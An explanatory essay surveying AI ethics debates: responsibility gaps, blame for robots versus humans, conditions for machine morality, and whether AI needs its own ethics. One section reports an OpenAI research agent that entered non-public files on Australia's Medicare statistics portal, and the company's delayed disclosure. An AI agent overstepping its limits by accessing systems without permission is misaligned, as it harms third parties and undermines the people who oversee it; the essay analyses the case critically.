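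*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the argument for today's AI agents. No user, developer or deployer has complete control of an agent, and the agent has no legal personhood, so it may commit a crime for which no one is responsible. But liability doesn't always require complete control. Employers don't completely control their staff, yet in many legal systems a firm must pay if its courier carelessly runs someone over on a delivery. Companies can be liable even when no single director knew enough to be at fault. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that the law treats AI systems like dogs, as objects that can injure people but cannot be liable. Courts have long made owners pay for injuries their dogs cause.

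These comparisons are better at showing who should pay than who deserves blame. An animal's owner may owe damages for a bite she could not have prevented, without deserving blame for it. Matthias mostly treats legal liability and moral responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because a legislature can assign liability without finding anyone at fault. The worry is more serious in criminal law, where guilt usually depends on what the accused intended or knew. If an AI agent commits fraud that no human intended or suspected, the victims may get compensation without anyone being convicted.

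Lauwaert and Oimann think a machine cannot itself be responsible at present, because blaming something is pointless if blame cannot affect it. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility, and regards holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that can aim to correct future behaviour as well as punish past behaviour. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that people will need ways to hold some AI agents accountable, particularly agents whose owner nobody can find. Although a company feels nothing, courts can fine it effectively because the people in it mind losing money. An agent without an owner may have nobody behind it who would mind.

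*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario in which people treat an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. It also raises the question of whether all versions of a machine should be held responsible for what one of them did. The law on minors offers little help with that question because each child grows up as a separate individual.

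Some philosophers accept that there may be responsibility gaps but doubt that they matter much. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about the gaps to explain what the problem is. Lauwaert and Oimann consider two answers. If the purpose of blame is to prevent a repetition, a programmer may be able to repair the system without anyone being punished. If the purpose is to affirm the victim's worth, a funeral can do that too. The second suggestion is less convincing, since a family that has buried a son may still reasonably want someone to explain his death. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and welcomes some gaps, because machines might spare people some terrible decisions.

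Kiener (2025) thinks the real difficulty is that so many people are responsible. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, one man had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light. Lauwaert and Oimann use the disaster to distinguish a responsibility gap from the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible but it is hard to tell how responsible each one is. Much of what people call a responsibility gap in AI seems to be this second problem. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the remaining disagreement to an older one about what part attitudes such as resentment play in responsibility. Someone who thinks being responsible means owing an explanation will find fewer gaps than someone who thinks it means deserving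 resentment.

### Who answered for the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards on public models, and that its task was to research medical spending. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

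The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests. On 10 September it emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

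On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Kwon said that the breach should not have happened and that the company should have told the people affected much sooner. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explains that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also told the committee that staff had seen the breach as a technical situation and so had contacted their technical counterparts.

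The late notice is easy to judge because no machine was involved. People at OpenAI knew for 29 days that their agent had entered a foreign government's system and did not tell that government. If a human contractor had broken into the portal, his employer would have had the same duty to report it. The breach itself is a better test of Matthias's argument. Probably nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the agent would turn to this portal that morning. But a developer that gives an agent internet access without the usual safeguards can foresee that it may enter systems without permission, just as the commander can foresee that a drone may pick the wrong target. Kwon called the access accidental but still apologised for it.

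Services Australia also had duties, since it ran a public website with a weakness that an agent could exploit. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This case looks much more like the ferry than the robot dog, because at least two organisations had something to explain.

An apology is weaker evidence of responsibility than it may seem. A company that wants to do business in Australia has reasons to apologise whether or not it deserves blame, and Kwon spoke for the company without naming anyone who had made a mistake. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach broke Australian law. The damage was also slight, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. If the agent had shut down a hospital's records and a patient had died, an executive's apology might have satisfied very few people, and it would have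 become urgent to decide who was personally to blame.

The case clearly shows a policy vacuum of the kind Moor described. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary disclosures, because nobody had settled when a developer must report what its agent has done. The government is considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans to introduce legislation on AI safety in 2027. A rule with a deadline would fill this vacuum, and it would rest on the ordinary principle that people who may have been harmed ought to hear about it in time to protect themselves.

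### Whether people hold machines to the same standards

Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, compared how people judge a robot and a human facing the same moral choice. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, people read about a train in a coal mine that had lost its brakes and was about to kill the four miners on board. Depending on the version, a repairman or a state-of-the-art repair robot could switch the train to a side track, where it would kill a single miner. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the man to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed it more than the man if it did not. They generally thought the man was permitted to switch the train, but they blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing.

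Malle and colleagues returned to the question in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), which reports thirteen studies with more than 7,000 participants, including some in Japan. People's views about what a human and a robot ought to do were broadly similar. The only difference that held up was in blame for inaction. People blamed the robot more than the human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. Participants may have sympathised with a human facing an impossible decision but not with a robot, though the evidence for this explanation was mixed. The later studies therefore weaken the idea that people have a separate morality for machines.

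In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) asked whether machines should make such choices at all. Across nine studies, people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. This aversion was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel, and it persisted even when the decisions turned out well. Limiting the machine to giving advice, or describing it as more expert, reduced the aversion somewhat but did not remove it. These results are compatible with Malle's findings, because a person can want a robot already at the switch to divert the train and still wish that a human had been put there instead.

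People who blame a machine may still blame the humans involved. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which maps the debate over responsibility gaps, cites research by Noh in which laypeople assigned responsibility to both the humans and the AI systems. But all these studies describe what people think about invented cases, and the participants might be wrong.

Blaming a robot and a human differently could be justified without a separate morality for machines. Fear and shock excuse a repairman who has seconds to decide whether to kill someone. If a robot feels no fear, it lacks that excuse, although the same standard applies to both. The robot's behaviour at the switch also reflects choices that its makers had months to consider. A participant who blames the robot may therefore be criticising its makers' policy, and people judge a policy more strictly than a reaction in an emergency.

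The aversion Bigman and Gray found is harder to assess. A defendant might reasonably want a human judge because a judge can explain the sentence to him and can be required to justify it to a higher court. If he would object just as much to a machine that could do both and made fewer mistakes, he would need another reason. He might say that only someone who can suffer understands what prison is. That could be a good reason, but it is a claim about what punishment requires, and it would apply equally to a human judge incapable of sympathy.

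People also apply different standards to one another according to their roles. Suppose a woman is accused of fraud. Her friend may take her side, lend her money and visit her every week, but a judge who did any of this would have to withdraw from the case. No one concludes that judges and friends need different ethical theories. A utilitarian can say that people live better with impartial courts and partial friends. A Kantian can say that the judge, unlike the friend, has accepted a public office on terms that everyone could agree to. Under either theory, the judge and the friend have different duties because their situations differ.

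The same reasoning applies to AI systems. When the daughter asks a chatbot about her parents, its role resembles a counsellor's, so its makers should have it keep her confidence and tell her the drawbacks of both choices. They need not make it side with her against her family, as a loyal friend might. When she gives an agent a task, its role is closest to an employee's, so it should stay within its instructions and respect other people's rights. A human researcher who broke into the Medicare portal to finish a report on medical spending would also have violated those limits.

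Some features of the machine change what the role requires. A counsellor with an odd opinion about filial duty affects a few dozen clients, while a chatbot with the same opinion repeats it to people in communities all over the world, so its makers have reason to be more restrained than a counsellor needs to be. This makes the role distinctive in Boddington's sense, and the same reason for restraint applies to broadcasters.

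### What it would take for an AI to have its own ethics

The standards so far have been human ones, applied to machines or their makers. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks when it would make sense to say that a machine had its own ethics, and proposes three conditions, all of which the machine would have to meet.

1. Moral reasoning: the system can work out which moral principles it should follow, as well as apply principles that someone has given it.
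2. Moral intentionality: it aims to do what is right, and the aim rests on principles it reached by its own reasoning.
3. Moral reflection: it can examine its moral framework and revise it when it finds an inconsistency.

A driverless car that avoids pedestrians because it is programmed to lacks moral intentionality. A military drone that learns in simulation to spare medics because it loses points for killing them has not reflected in Lu's sense. To satisfy all three conditions, the daughter's chatbot would have to work out for itself what grown children owe their parents and advise her on that basis. If it then noticed that it was telling daughters to stay and sons to leave, it would have to change its principles or find a good reason for the difference.

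The conditions concern what a system can do and do not include consciousness. Lu supports this with two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers credited massive calculation and human-written rules for judging positions. When AlphaGo later beat the best players of the board game Go, professionals began to study moves it had discovered, and many people found it natural to say it understood the game. Lu thinks the same shift could happen with morality if a system developed principles nobody had supplied, dealt well with new cases, and taught people something.

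One objection is that this treats a machine as if it were human. Lu replies that he attributes abilities to the system, not inner experience. A second objection is that a clever enough mimic could display all three abilities without possessing any morality. Lu answers that scientists never have to rule out every possible mimic and may accept the best explanation of the behaviour. He leaves open whether a full moral agent would also have to be conscious.

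The comparison with Go has a weakness that these replies don't address. Everyone agrees on who won a game of Go, so a surprising move that wins is a discovery. If a chatbot said that grown children owe their parents nothing, people couldn't check a final score to see whether it had discovered a moral truth or made a mistake. They would have to examine its reasons, and their verdict would depend on moral views they already held.

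Lu holds that no present system has its own ethics, and that what people call AI ethics is an extension of the ethics of the designers, and sometimes of the users. Lu is right that the values come from human beings, but somewhat overstates how far designers choose them. A chatbot can acquire a tendency that no designer thought about, as in the case of the raters who preferred encouraging replies. Getting values from other people is also not enough to disqualify a system from having its own ethics, because children get their first values from others too. On Lu's account, those values become the children's own because they can later question and revise them.

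Whether current language models can do anything like this is disputed. Lu denies that they reason morally, saying that they produce apparent moral judgments by predicting the next fragment of text and cannot derive the principles they ought to follow. The point about prediction gives his denial little support, because he himself judges a system by the tasks it can perform, not by how it performs them, and AlphaGo played Go by calculating which move was most likely to win. He needs evidence that the models fail at moral reasoning.

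Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed the tests that might supply such evidence and found that most of them measure something else. They distinguish two problems. In the value problem, a model has to predict how a population would judge a moral question. The target is the distribution P(j | q, π), the probability of each judgment j given the question q and the population π. In the norm problem, the model receives a question and a moral theory T, and has to produce a judgment with a justification that validly derives it from T and the relevant facts. Success at one does not imply success at the other. A model could correctly report that 60% of people in some country think the daughter should stay without being able to say what a Kantian should conclude about her, or it could argue validly from Kant to a conclusion that most people reject.

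Kierans and colleagues criticize researchers for often treating tests of values as tests of reasoning. A questionnaire can show that a model treats harm as important, but a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist all treat harm as important and may still disagree about what to do. They cite a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues gave language models one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete wrongs. The models were consistent within each questionnaire, but the values they endorsed in the abstract conflicted with their judgments of particular cases. A person who answered the same way would have something to reflect on, in Lu's sense.

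A few newer tests assess the reasoning itself. MoralLens, by Samway and colleagues (2025), sorts the reasons that models give in trolley-style dilemmas into sixteen kinds. Samway and colleagues found that the reasoning that models wrote before answering tended to appeal to duties, while the explanations they gave afterwards tended to appeal to consequences. If so, at least one of the two does not reliably show how the model reached its answer, though people also rationalise their decisions after the fact. MoReBench, by Chiu and colleagues (2025), scores a model's reasoning against a list of points for each scenario. Kierans and colleagues object that a model can score well with a brief answer that covers the listed points and reveals little of its reasoning, and that it may mention a consideration without using it.

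They found no existing test that met all their requirements, which include a shared account of what each moral theory implies and a check on whether the model notices the morally relevant features of a case. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether current models can reason morally. Lu's first condition is that the system can work out which principles to adopt. Even a perfect test of the norm problem wouldn't assess this, because the examiner would supply the theory.

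If a system ever met the three conditions, Lu expects metaethics to face new questions about the nature of human ethics and of the AI's ethics, each considered from both the human and the AI's point of view. He suggests that an AI which strictly followed its own principles might conclude that a self-described utilitarian who mostly obeys local custom was lying about her beliefs. He thinks theories framed around human beings might then need substantial revision. But he denies that a second ethics would prove moral relativism, since the humans or the AI could be mistaken, and both might come to agree by testing their judgments against reasons and counterexamples. He also says that having its own ethics would not by itself make a system morally responsible, because responsibility may require a kind of freedom or feeling that the three conditions leave out. An agent that met all three could still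 break into a government website, and its developer would still have to explain why it was able to.

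## Arguments against a separate ethics for AI

In *To Each Technology Its Own Ethics*, Sætra and Danaher (2022) accept that every technology raises ethical questions but deny that each one needs its own ethics. Suppose a care home buys a talking companion robot that sends recordings of what residents say to its manufacturer, and a resident's son complains that his mother never agreed to this. His complaint could belong to robot ethics, AI ethics, data ethics, internet ethics and the much older ethics of looking after people who depend on others.

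They object to the growing number of fields for three reasons. The boundaries between the fields are unclear, as the robot example shows. Researchers duplicate work, since computer ethics already covered many of the issues in AI ethics, and people studied privacy and surveillance long before anyone spoke of data ethics. Specialists may also overlook more fundamental insights. For example, someone who reads only about learning machines might not know the old debate about the drunk driver who happens to hit nobody.

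Sætra and Danaher arrange the fields in a hierarchy and want researchers to do more work at its higher, more general levels. Robot ethics would keep only the questions that arise because an AI system has a body, such as whether a robot may hold on to a resident who is trying to stand up. The question of whether machines have moral status would belong to a higher level. They do not object to special guidelines for AI professionals, because practitioners' needs don't have to match the divisions of an academic subject.

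This is mainly an argument about how to organise research, but the complaint about neglected insights also bears on whether the ethics of AI differs from ordinary ethics, because people who don't know the older answers will overestimate how many of AI's problems are new.

### The case for specialised fields

Llorca Albareda and Rueda object first that Sætra and Danaher discuss fields that mostly concern computing and leave out nanoethics, neuroethics and the ethics of genetics, which are easier to tell apart. These three examples show that a field devoted to one technology can have fairly clear limits. They don't do much to support treating AI ethics as a separate field, however, because it is one of the closely related computing fields, whose boundaries Llorca Albareda and Rueda admit are a problem.

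The history of nanoethics offers some support to both sides. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, draw on it for lessons about the ethics of quantum technologies. They warn of a "novelty trap", in which promoters promise a revolution, sceptics expect new dangers in response, and the promoters then reply that nothing much has changed. Ethicists also have incentives to emphasise novelty, including research funding. But they also recognise a "nothing-new trap", in which people dismiss a development as a repetition of past concerns. Early nanoethics seems to have come close to this when researchers took over lists of issues from bioethics with little thought about what was specific to nanotechnology, and the debate shrank to routine checklists.

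Llorca Albareda and Rueda also think the duplication proves less than it seems. If two hospital departments keep ordering the same blood test, they need to share their results, but neither has to close. They favour a mixed model of applied ethics, in which specialists still have to study how a particular device affects what people notice and do. For instance, a resident may confide in the care-home robot because it seems to listen, and nobody would learn this from a general theory of privacy.

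Their last reply is that disciplines don't need sharp boundaries, since neighbouring sciences share concepts and problems, and the boundaries between them move over time. This is true, but if shared problems never count against a proposed field, it is hard to rule out a separate ethics for any technology, even spreadsheets. Researchers in a new field ought at least to find things that neighbouring fields miss, and to stay in contact with people working in those fields. *Neuroethics and AI ethics* observes that ethicists usually pursue its two subjects separately, although neuroscience and AI have a long history of collaboration, and it proposes that they work together. Llorca Albareda and Rueda could welcome this proposal as an example of a porous boundary, but Sætra and Danaher could ask why the two subjects needed separate fields.

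Pareto Boada and Torras (2024) argue in *To each technology its own ethics?* that neither side settles what kind of discipline the ethics of technology is. They classify it as a "subsidiary applied ethics", which they argue makes a separate ethics for each technology inappropriate. They therefore side with Sætra and Danaher, but their reason doesn't depend on how much the fields overlap. One reason to regard technology ethics as subsidiary is that technologies serve activities with their own aims and standards. The robot is in the home to support care, and a good carer would have the same duties to the residents if the home replaced it with a tape recorder.

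### Norms that already apply

Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that treating AI as new moral ground can do harm as well as waste effort, because it gives developers an excuse to ignore the norms of the practices they enter. He builds on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's explanation of why people object to some uses of information and not to others. The distinction between public and private information doesn't explain this well. A patient who tells her therapist about her drinking may expect him to discuss it with a supervising colleague, but she would be horrified if he gave the same information to an advertiser, because the recipient and the terms of sharing would be different.

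Nissenbaum thinks that each social setting has norms about how information flows, which people have developed over time to protect one another and to balance power. A technology that breaks one of these norms is a prima facie violation of contextual integrity, so it needs a justification. A defender can justify the new practice by showing that it serves the setting's values and purposes better than the old norm did. Mussgnug extends the idea beyond information to everything else that experienced practitioners expect of one another, including methods, procedures and standards of evidence.

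His first case is mental health care, where therapists are expensive and scarce and many companies offer chatbots instead. Sensitive data from such services has gone to other businesses, for example for targeted marketing. Even the non-profit Crisis Text Line shared user data with a for-profit spin-off that made AI for customer service. This sharing breaches the norm of therapeutic confidentiality, which rules out giving such information to commercial firms without meaningful informed consent. A company that offers a service comparable to therapy invites the trust that people place in therapists. It could hardly defend itself by saying it never claimed to be a therapist, just as an unlicensed counsellor who sold her notes could hardly cite her lack of a licence as a defence.

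The other norm at stake in this case is differential diagnosis, in which a clinician considers the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and eliminates them one by one. If a man is restless and can't sleep, she might check for an overactive thyroid before she diagnoses anxiety. She also has to weigh the benefits of early treatment against the risk that the patient will start to behave as the label suggests. Researchers have proposed systems that would skip this deliberation and detect conditions such as depression from a person's tone of voice, facial expression or social media posts. Mussgnug adds that some people now diagnose themselves with a chatbot and then see a professional only for confirmation and medication.

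He says that machine-learning systems work purely from statistical correlation and lack the awareness that a responsible diagnosis requires. This may be too sweeping for language models, which can ask the restless man about his thyroid before they suggest anything. But the argument doesn't depend on his claim, because the norm requires anyone who makes a diagnosis to rule out the alternatives, and people can test whether a particular chatbot does so.

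In Mussgnug's second case, from international development, researchers train models on satellite and mobile-phone data to estimate poverty cheaply and in fine geographical detail. In traditional poverty research, experts have to justify the measure they choose, explain what it leaves out and test whether it is valid. Machine-learning researchers commonly omit these steps. This breaches a methodological norm, but the consequences can be unjust. If a drought kills a village's goats, the families are suddenly destitute, but their roofs and roads look the same from above. Mussgnug cites studies in which AI predictions missed short-term changes in people's livelihoods and underestimated extreme poverty. An aid agency that relied on such predictions might send too little to the people who needed it most.

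Interpretability is also a norm of poverty research. Researchers try to make the design of a poverty index clear so that aid workers can judge whether it suits their purpose and communities can understand why one village received help and another didn't. If an opaque model determines who gets aid, villagers may be unable to challenge the decision. This supports Ratti's view that explainability is less peculiar to AI than it seems, since poverty researchers had reasons to demand it that were unrelated to machine learning.

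An agency could reply that its last household survey is ten years old and that a rough estimate is better than none. Mussgnug's approach allows this defence if the agency compares the two and is open about the limits of its estimates. He objects when developers abandon a norm without knowing it exists.

### Who has to justify a departure

Mussgnug is concerned that treating AI as a new domain shifts the burden of justification. If a diagnostic app is considered part of psychiatry, its makers must meet psychiatric standards from the start. But if it belongs to a separate domain called AI, someone has to argue for importing each of those standards, and developers can easily regard them as optional. Mussgnug finds traces of this view even in work he admires. In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach advised AI researchers to adopt social scientists' methods for checking that a number measures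 what it is meant to measure. He agrees with the advice but dislikes the suggestion that these methods come from outside, because anyone who estimates poverty is already obliged to use them.

He also thinks the idea of a separate ethics for AI suits the people who hold it, because it lets a developer work on medical AI one day and accounting the next without learning the norms of either, and gives ethicists a new field to claim.

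Mussgnug gives less evidence that the idea of a separate ethics for AI causes developers to neglect existing norms. Companies that share data for marketing have an obvious financial motive, and a programmer may never have heard how economists validate a poverty index, whatever philosophers write about AI. Mussgnug claims only that some AI ethics can contribute to the disregard for norms and seem to legitimise it. His two cases still show why the idea would be a bad excuse for that disregard, even if no developer has ever used it.

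His alternative, which he calls integrative AI ethics, begins with a presumption in favour of established norms, many of which reflect lessons from past failures. The principles of medical research, for example, owe much to the crimes of doctors in Nazi concentration camps and to the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. An ethicist who invents principles for AI without consulting such norms loses the benefit of that experience. Mussgnug compares this with agricultural reform in the Global South by experts who don't understand why local people farm as they do.

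He wants a change of emphasis rather than an end to all research on AI in particular or to all rules that apply across different practices. He therefore prefers the British approach to regulation, which focuses on the contexts in which people use AI, to the European Union's AI Act, which sets rules across sectors. Some of the experts interviewed for *Integrating ethics in AI development* similarly thought that existing ethical frameworks in health care could guide the development of AI, at least initially. However, medicine has an unusually rich set of norms, and companies that make chatbots for general conversation will find fewer norms to preserve.

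Established norms can also be bad. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder, so a diagnostic app that followed the best practice of 1970 would have harmed many of the people it classified. Mussgnug accepts this, and he sees the introduction of AI as an opportunity to reconsider norms that rest on racism, sexism or colonial attitudes. He asks reformers to respect a norm until they can explain what is wrong with it. His position partly answers Johnson's objection that extending existing arrangements assumes they are ideal.

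It is less clear where the reformers should get their standards. Nissenbaum's test refers to the practice's own purposes, but some psychiatrists in 1970 would have said that curing homosexuality was one of psychiatry's purposes. Their critics could use psychiatry's own standards of evidence against them, but could also appeal to equal respect for persons, which doesn't belong to any single practice. The norms of a practice therefore can't supply all of AI ethics, even when the practice is as old as medicine.

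### Systems without a single practice

Mussgnug's argument concerns AI systems built for particular tasks, which he took to be the vast majority of work in AI when he wrote in January 2025. Language-model agents that can both research medical spending and arrange a move abroad do not fit this description well. He deliberately excludes artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous systems that match or exceed human intelligence, which he grants might arguably require people to fundamentally rethink their norms.

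Developers train foundation models on broad data to serve many purposes, so even a model without general intelligence has no single practice whose norms it could follow. Mussgnug replies that developers must therefore respect the norms of every practice in which people use the model, or justify departing from them. He compares the model to a person who works in finance, meets friends at home and goes to church on Sundays, and who must follow the norms of each role. He expects that developers will need some combination of making models that adapt to their setting, training separate versions for different settings, and prohibiting some uses. He concedes that this is "a tall order".

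His comparison works well when the setting is obvious. A chatbot helping someone draft a will can follow the standards of a careful lawyer. The setting is less clear for the woman deciding whether to leave her elderly parents. A counsellor would help her find out what she wanted, a social worker might first ask whether her father was safe on the stairs, and a priest might remind her of a commandment. People usually know whether they are in a bank or a church, but here the chatbot's developer has to decide which setting the message belongs to. The norms of counselling, social work and the priesthood do not cover that decision. The developer could fill the gap with a new rule, such as having the chatbot ask what kind of help she wants, and could derive this rule from the old principle of respecting her choices.

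### Principles borrowed from medicine

If the ethics of AI were separate from ordinary ethics, one might expect AI guidelines to contain some unfamiliar principles. Many such guidelines exist. Mussgnug cites a 2023 review by Corrêa and colleagues of two hundred guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes smaller reviews of 36, 47 and 70 documents.

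The two hundred guidelines converge mainly on transparency, reliability, justice, privacy and accountability. Another analysis condensed 47 principles into five: beneficence, nonmaleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four are Beauchamp and Childress's principles of medical ethics, and explicability is close to explainability, which Ratti traces to older principles. So the lists give little support to a separate AI ethics. But agreement on such general words can be shallow. Northpointe and ProPublica could both have signed a guideline favouring fairness and still disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair.

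Mussgnug thinks that AI principlism encourages the idea that AI is new moral territory, because it transfers a method from clinical care to a supposed "context of AI". He also reports that publication of guidelines peaked around 2018 and then declined sharply, as scandals continued and people lost faith in principles.

Brent Mittelstadt had explained in 2019, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, why principles might do less for AI than for medicine. He identified four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

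1. Common aims and fiduciary duties. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and must put the patients' interests first. AI developers have no comparable shared aim, and many work for companies that have to make a profit.
2. A professional history and norms. Doctors inherit a long tradition about what good practice is.
3. Proven methods for translating principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees and detailed codes, for example, which help doctors to apply a principle to a patient.
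4. Robust legal and professional accountability. A doctor who violates the standards of the profession can lose her licence.

These differences concern institutions. They give reason to doubt that principles will have much effect unless someone can enforce them. They don't call for a new moral theory, because they don't suggest that negligence or deception is any less wrong when a programmer is responsible for it. They also matter less when AI enters a practice that already has institutions to enforce its principles, since a regulator could require the seller of a diagnostic app to meet standards like those for a clinic.

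Ratti agrees with Mittelstadt that AI development does not resemble medicine as a profession, but he denies that the principles depend on this resemblance. Beauchamp and Childress derive them from what they call common morality, which they believe applies to everyone everywhere. Developing AI is human conduct, so the principles apply to it directly. On this interpretation, a list of AI principles is a reminder of ordinary morality and requires no new area of ethics. This helps explain why the lists look so familiar. It also suggests why they give so little guidance. Common morality requires a chatbot company to respect privacy, but it doesn't settle when a therapist may break a confidence.

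### What bioethics can teach

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski (2022), in *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics*, compare AI guidelines with the way bioethics developed. In the 1960s, the artificial kidney and the ventilator began to save many patients who would earlier have died, but life support left some in a permanent vegetative state. Such cases exposed a conceptual muddle of the kind Moor later found in computing, and people had to change the definition of death. Bioethics became a separate discipline, with about a hundred master's programmes worldwide, but it didn't acquire its own moral theory. Its pioneers included Kantians, utilitarians and followers of Thomas Aquinas.

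People with different ethical theories often agreed about cases, as the members of Toulmin's commission did, while people who shared a theory did not necessarily agree. So they can't simply have deduced their recommendations from their theories. In the 1980s critics proposed casuistry, which starts from the individual case. Others objected that no one can work out what to do from a description of a case without at least one value or principle. Most bioethicists ended up combining mid-level principles with reflective equilibrium.

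Hallamaa and Kalliokoski think that AI guidelines still follow the older, deductive model, in which designers are supposed to take a value from a document and apply it to their work. They cite a 2018 study in which McNamara and colleagues tested whether the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics affected the decisions of software engineers and students. Participants who had read the code made much the same decisions as those who had not. This was only one study of one code, and it tested the effect of reading a code, not of working under an enforced one, so its result is what Mittelstadt would predict.

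Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also see bioethics as a warning. Ethicists who work for hospitals or drug companies may learn to suggest small improvements when they ought to object. Bioethics also took its basic concepts from American circumstances, so it gave priority to individual autonomy and paid less attention to dependence, solidarity and the values of communities. AI developers who borrow its principles may also borrow this emphasis. If so, the chatbot may tend to tell the daughter to take the job before anyone has considered how her parents' community sees it.

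Hallamaa and Kalliokoski recommend that AI ethics learn from safety research. Safety researchers first blamed accidents on faulty machinery, then on human error, and later on the organisations in which people and machines worked together. Investigators who took a similar approach to the Medicare breach would ask which principle someone had violated, but also how OpenAI came to run the agent without the usual safeguards and why its warning came so late.

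### Principles in recent work

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often repeat the older criticisms. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, repeats the warning that a company can publish an ethics statement as a substitute for real accountability. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) says that guidelines rarely explain in practical detail how to select data, align a model or monitor it after release. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) says there is little evidence that guidelines have improved the design of AI systems, but it relies on Mittelstadt's 2019 paper for this and adds no new evidence. It also mentions surveys in which AI developers generally understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but felt pressure to focus on performance, and a more detailed list of principles would not relieve that pressure.

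The categories themselves can be hard to use. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) sorts people's instructions for coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, according to Australia's AI Ethics Principles. The principles overlap, especially human-centred values, fairness and accountability. Some of the instructions may also be ordinary engineering practice. An instruction not to delete files without permission could count as AI safety, but a careful engineer would tell a new colleague the same thing. Mussgnug could take this as a sign that software engineering already had the norm.

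Whether to keep principles is still disputed. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), which is addressed to software engineers, argues for going beyond principlism, partly because principles can conflict without any indication of which should take precedence. It also argues that a focus on principles neglects traditions such as utilitarianism and duty ethics. But these two traditions can conflict too, so an engineer who consults both may still need a way to choose between them.

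*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) keeps Beauchamp and Childress's principles for AI systems that seem human. One conflict it discusses is between affirming a marginalised user's identity and refusing to confirm a false belief about her circumstances. It accepts that principles alone are too abstract, but treats this as a reason to specify them for particular situations, which takes judgment rather than deduction.

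Specification does not answer one part of the objection, that people can specify the same principle in incompatible ways. One developer might take respect for autonomy to mean that the chatbot should ask the woman what she wants before it mentions her parents. Another might believe that people choose freely only when they keep their commitments in mind, and have the chatbot ask about her parents first. Both rules are clearly connected to the principle, but the principle doesn't determine which to use.

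## How communities' values conflict, and what a shared AI system adds

The two developers both value respect for autonomy but disagree about what it requires. Communities can conflict in the same way, but also over facts, over how much weight to give one value against another, and over values that have no common measure. The kind of conflict matters for a chatbot because information may settle a conflict over facts but does much less to resolve the others.

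Many conflicts that look moral are at least partly about facts. Enoch (2008) suggests in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that communities may treat their dead differently because they believe different things about what happens after death. In the daughter's case, one family may believe that old people decline quickly once strangers look after them, and another that professional care keeps them well for longer. If both families read the same good studies of home care, they might agree about what she should do.

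Other communities accept the same facts and values but rank the values differently. Suppose everyone agrees that the father will probably fall once or twice a year if his daughter leaves, and that her career will be duller if she stays. Both her colleagues and her parents' congregation value loyalty and independence, but her colleagues think the career matters more, while the congregation is more worried about the falls.

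A conflict over what a shared value requires can look much like this to an outsider. Two of the daughter's cousins agree that grown children must honour their parents, but one thinks this means living nearby and the other thinks sending home a good salary honours them more. Northpointe and ProPublica similarly disagreed about what fairness requires. Argument can help here, since the cousins can ask what honouring parents is for and whether these parents would feel honoured by money.

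Some values may have no common measure, so that no amount of one is worth a given amount of the other. Philosophers often test for this by imagining a small improvement to one option. If the job and staying at home were exactly equal in value, an extra thousand pounds of salary would make the job better. Most people would still be undecided, which suggests that neither option is better and that they aren't equal either. A sceptic can answer that the daughter doesn't know which is better, just as someone unsure which of two distant mountains is taller would still be unsure if one grew by a metre. On either view, a numerical score from a chatbot for each option would imply a precision that nobody has.

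### Whose values a community has

The same conflicts occur within communities and individual people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example of someone whose religion and nationality have directly opposed values about abortion. The daughter faces a milder version of this conflict if others in her profession expect her to go where the work is and her congregation expects her to stay.

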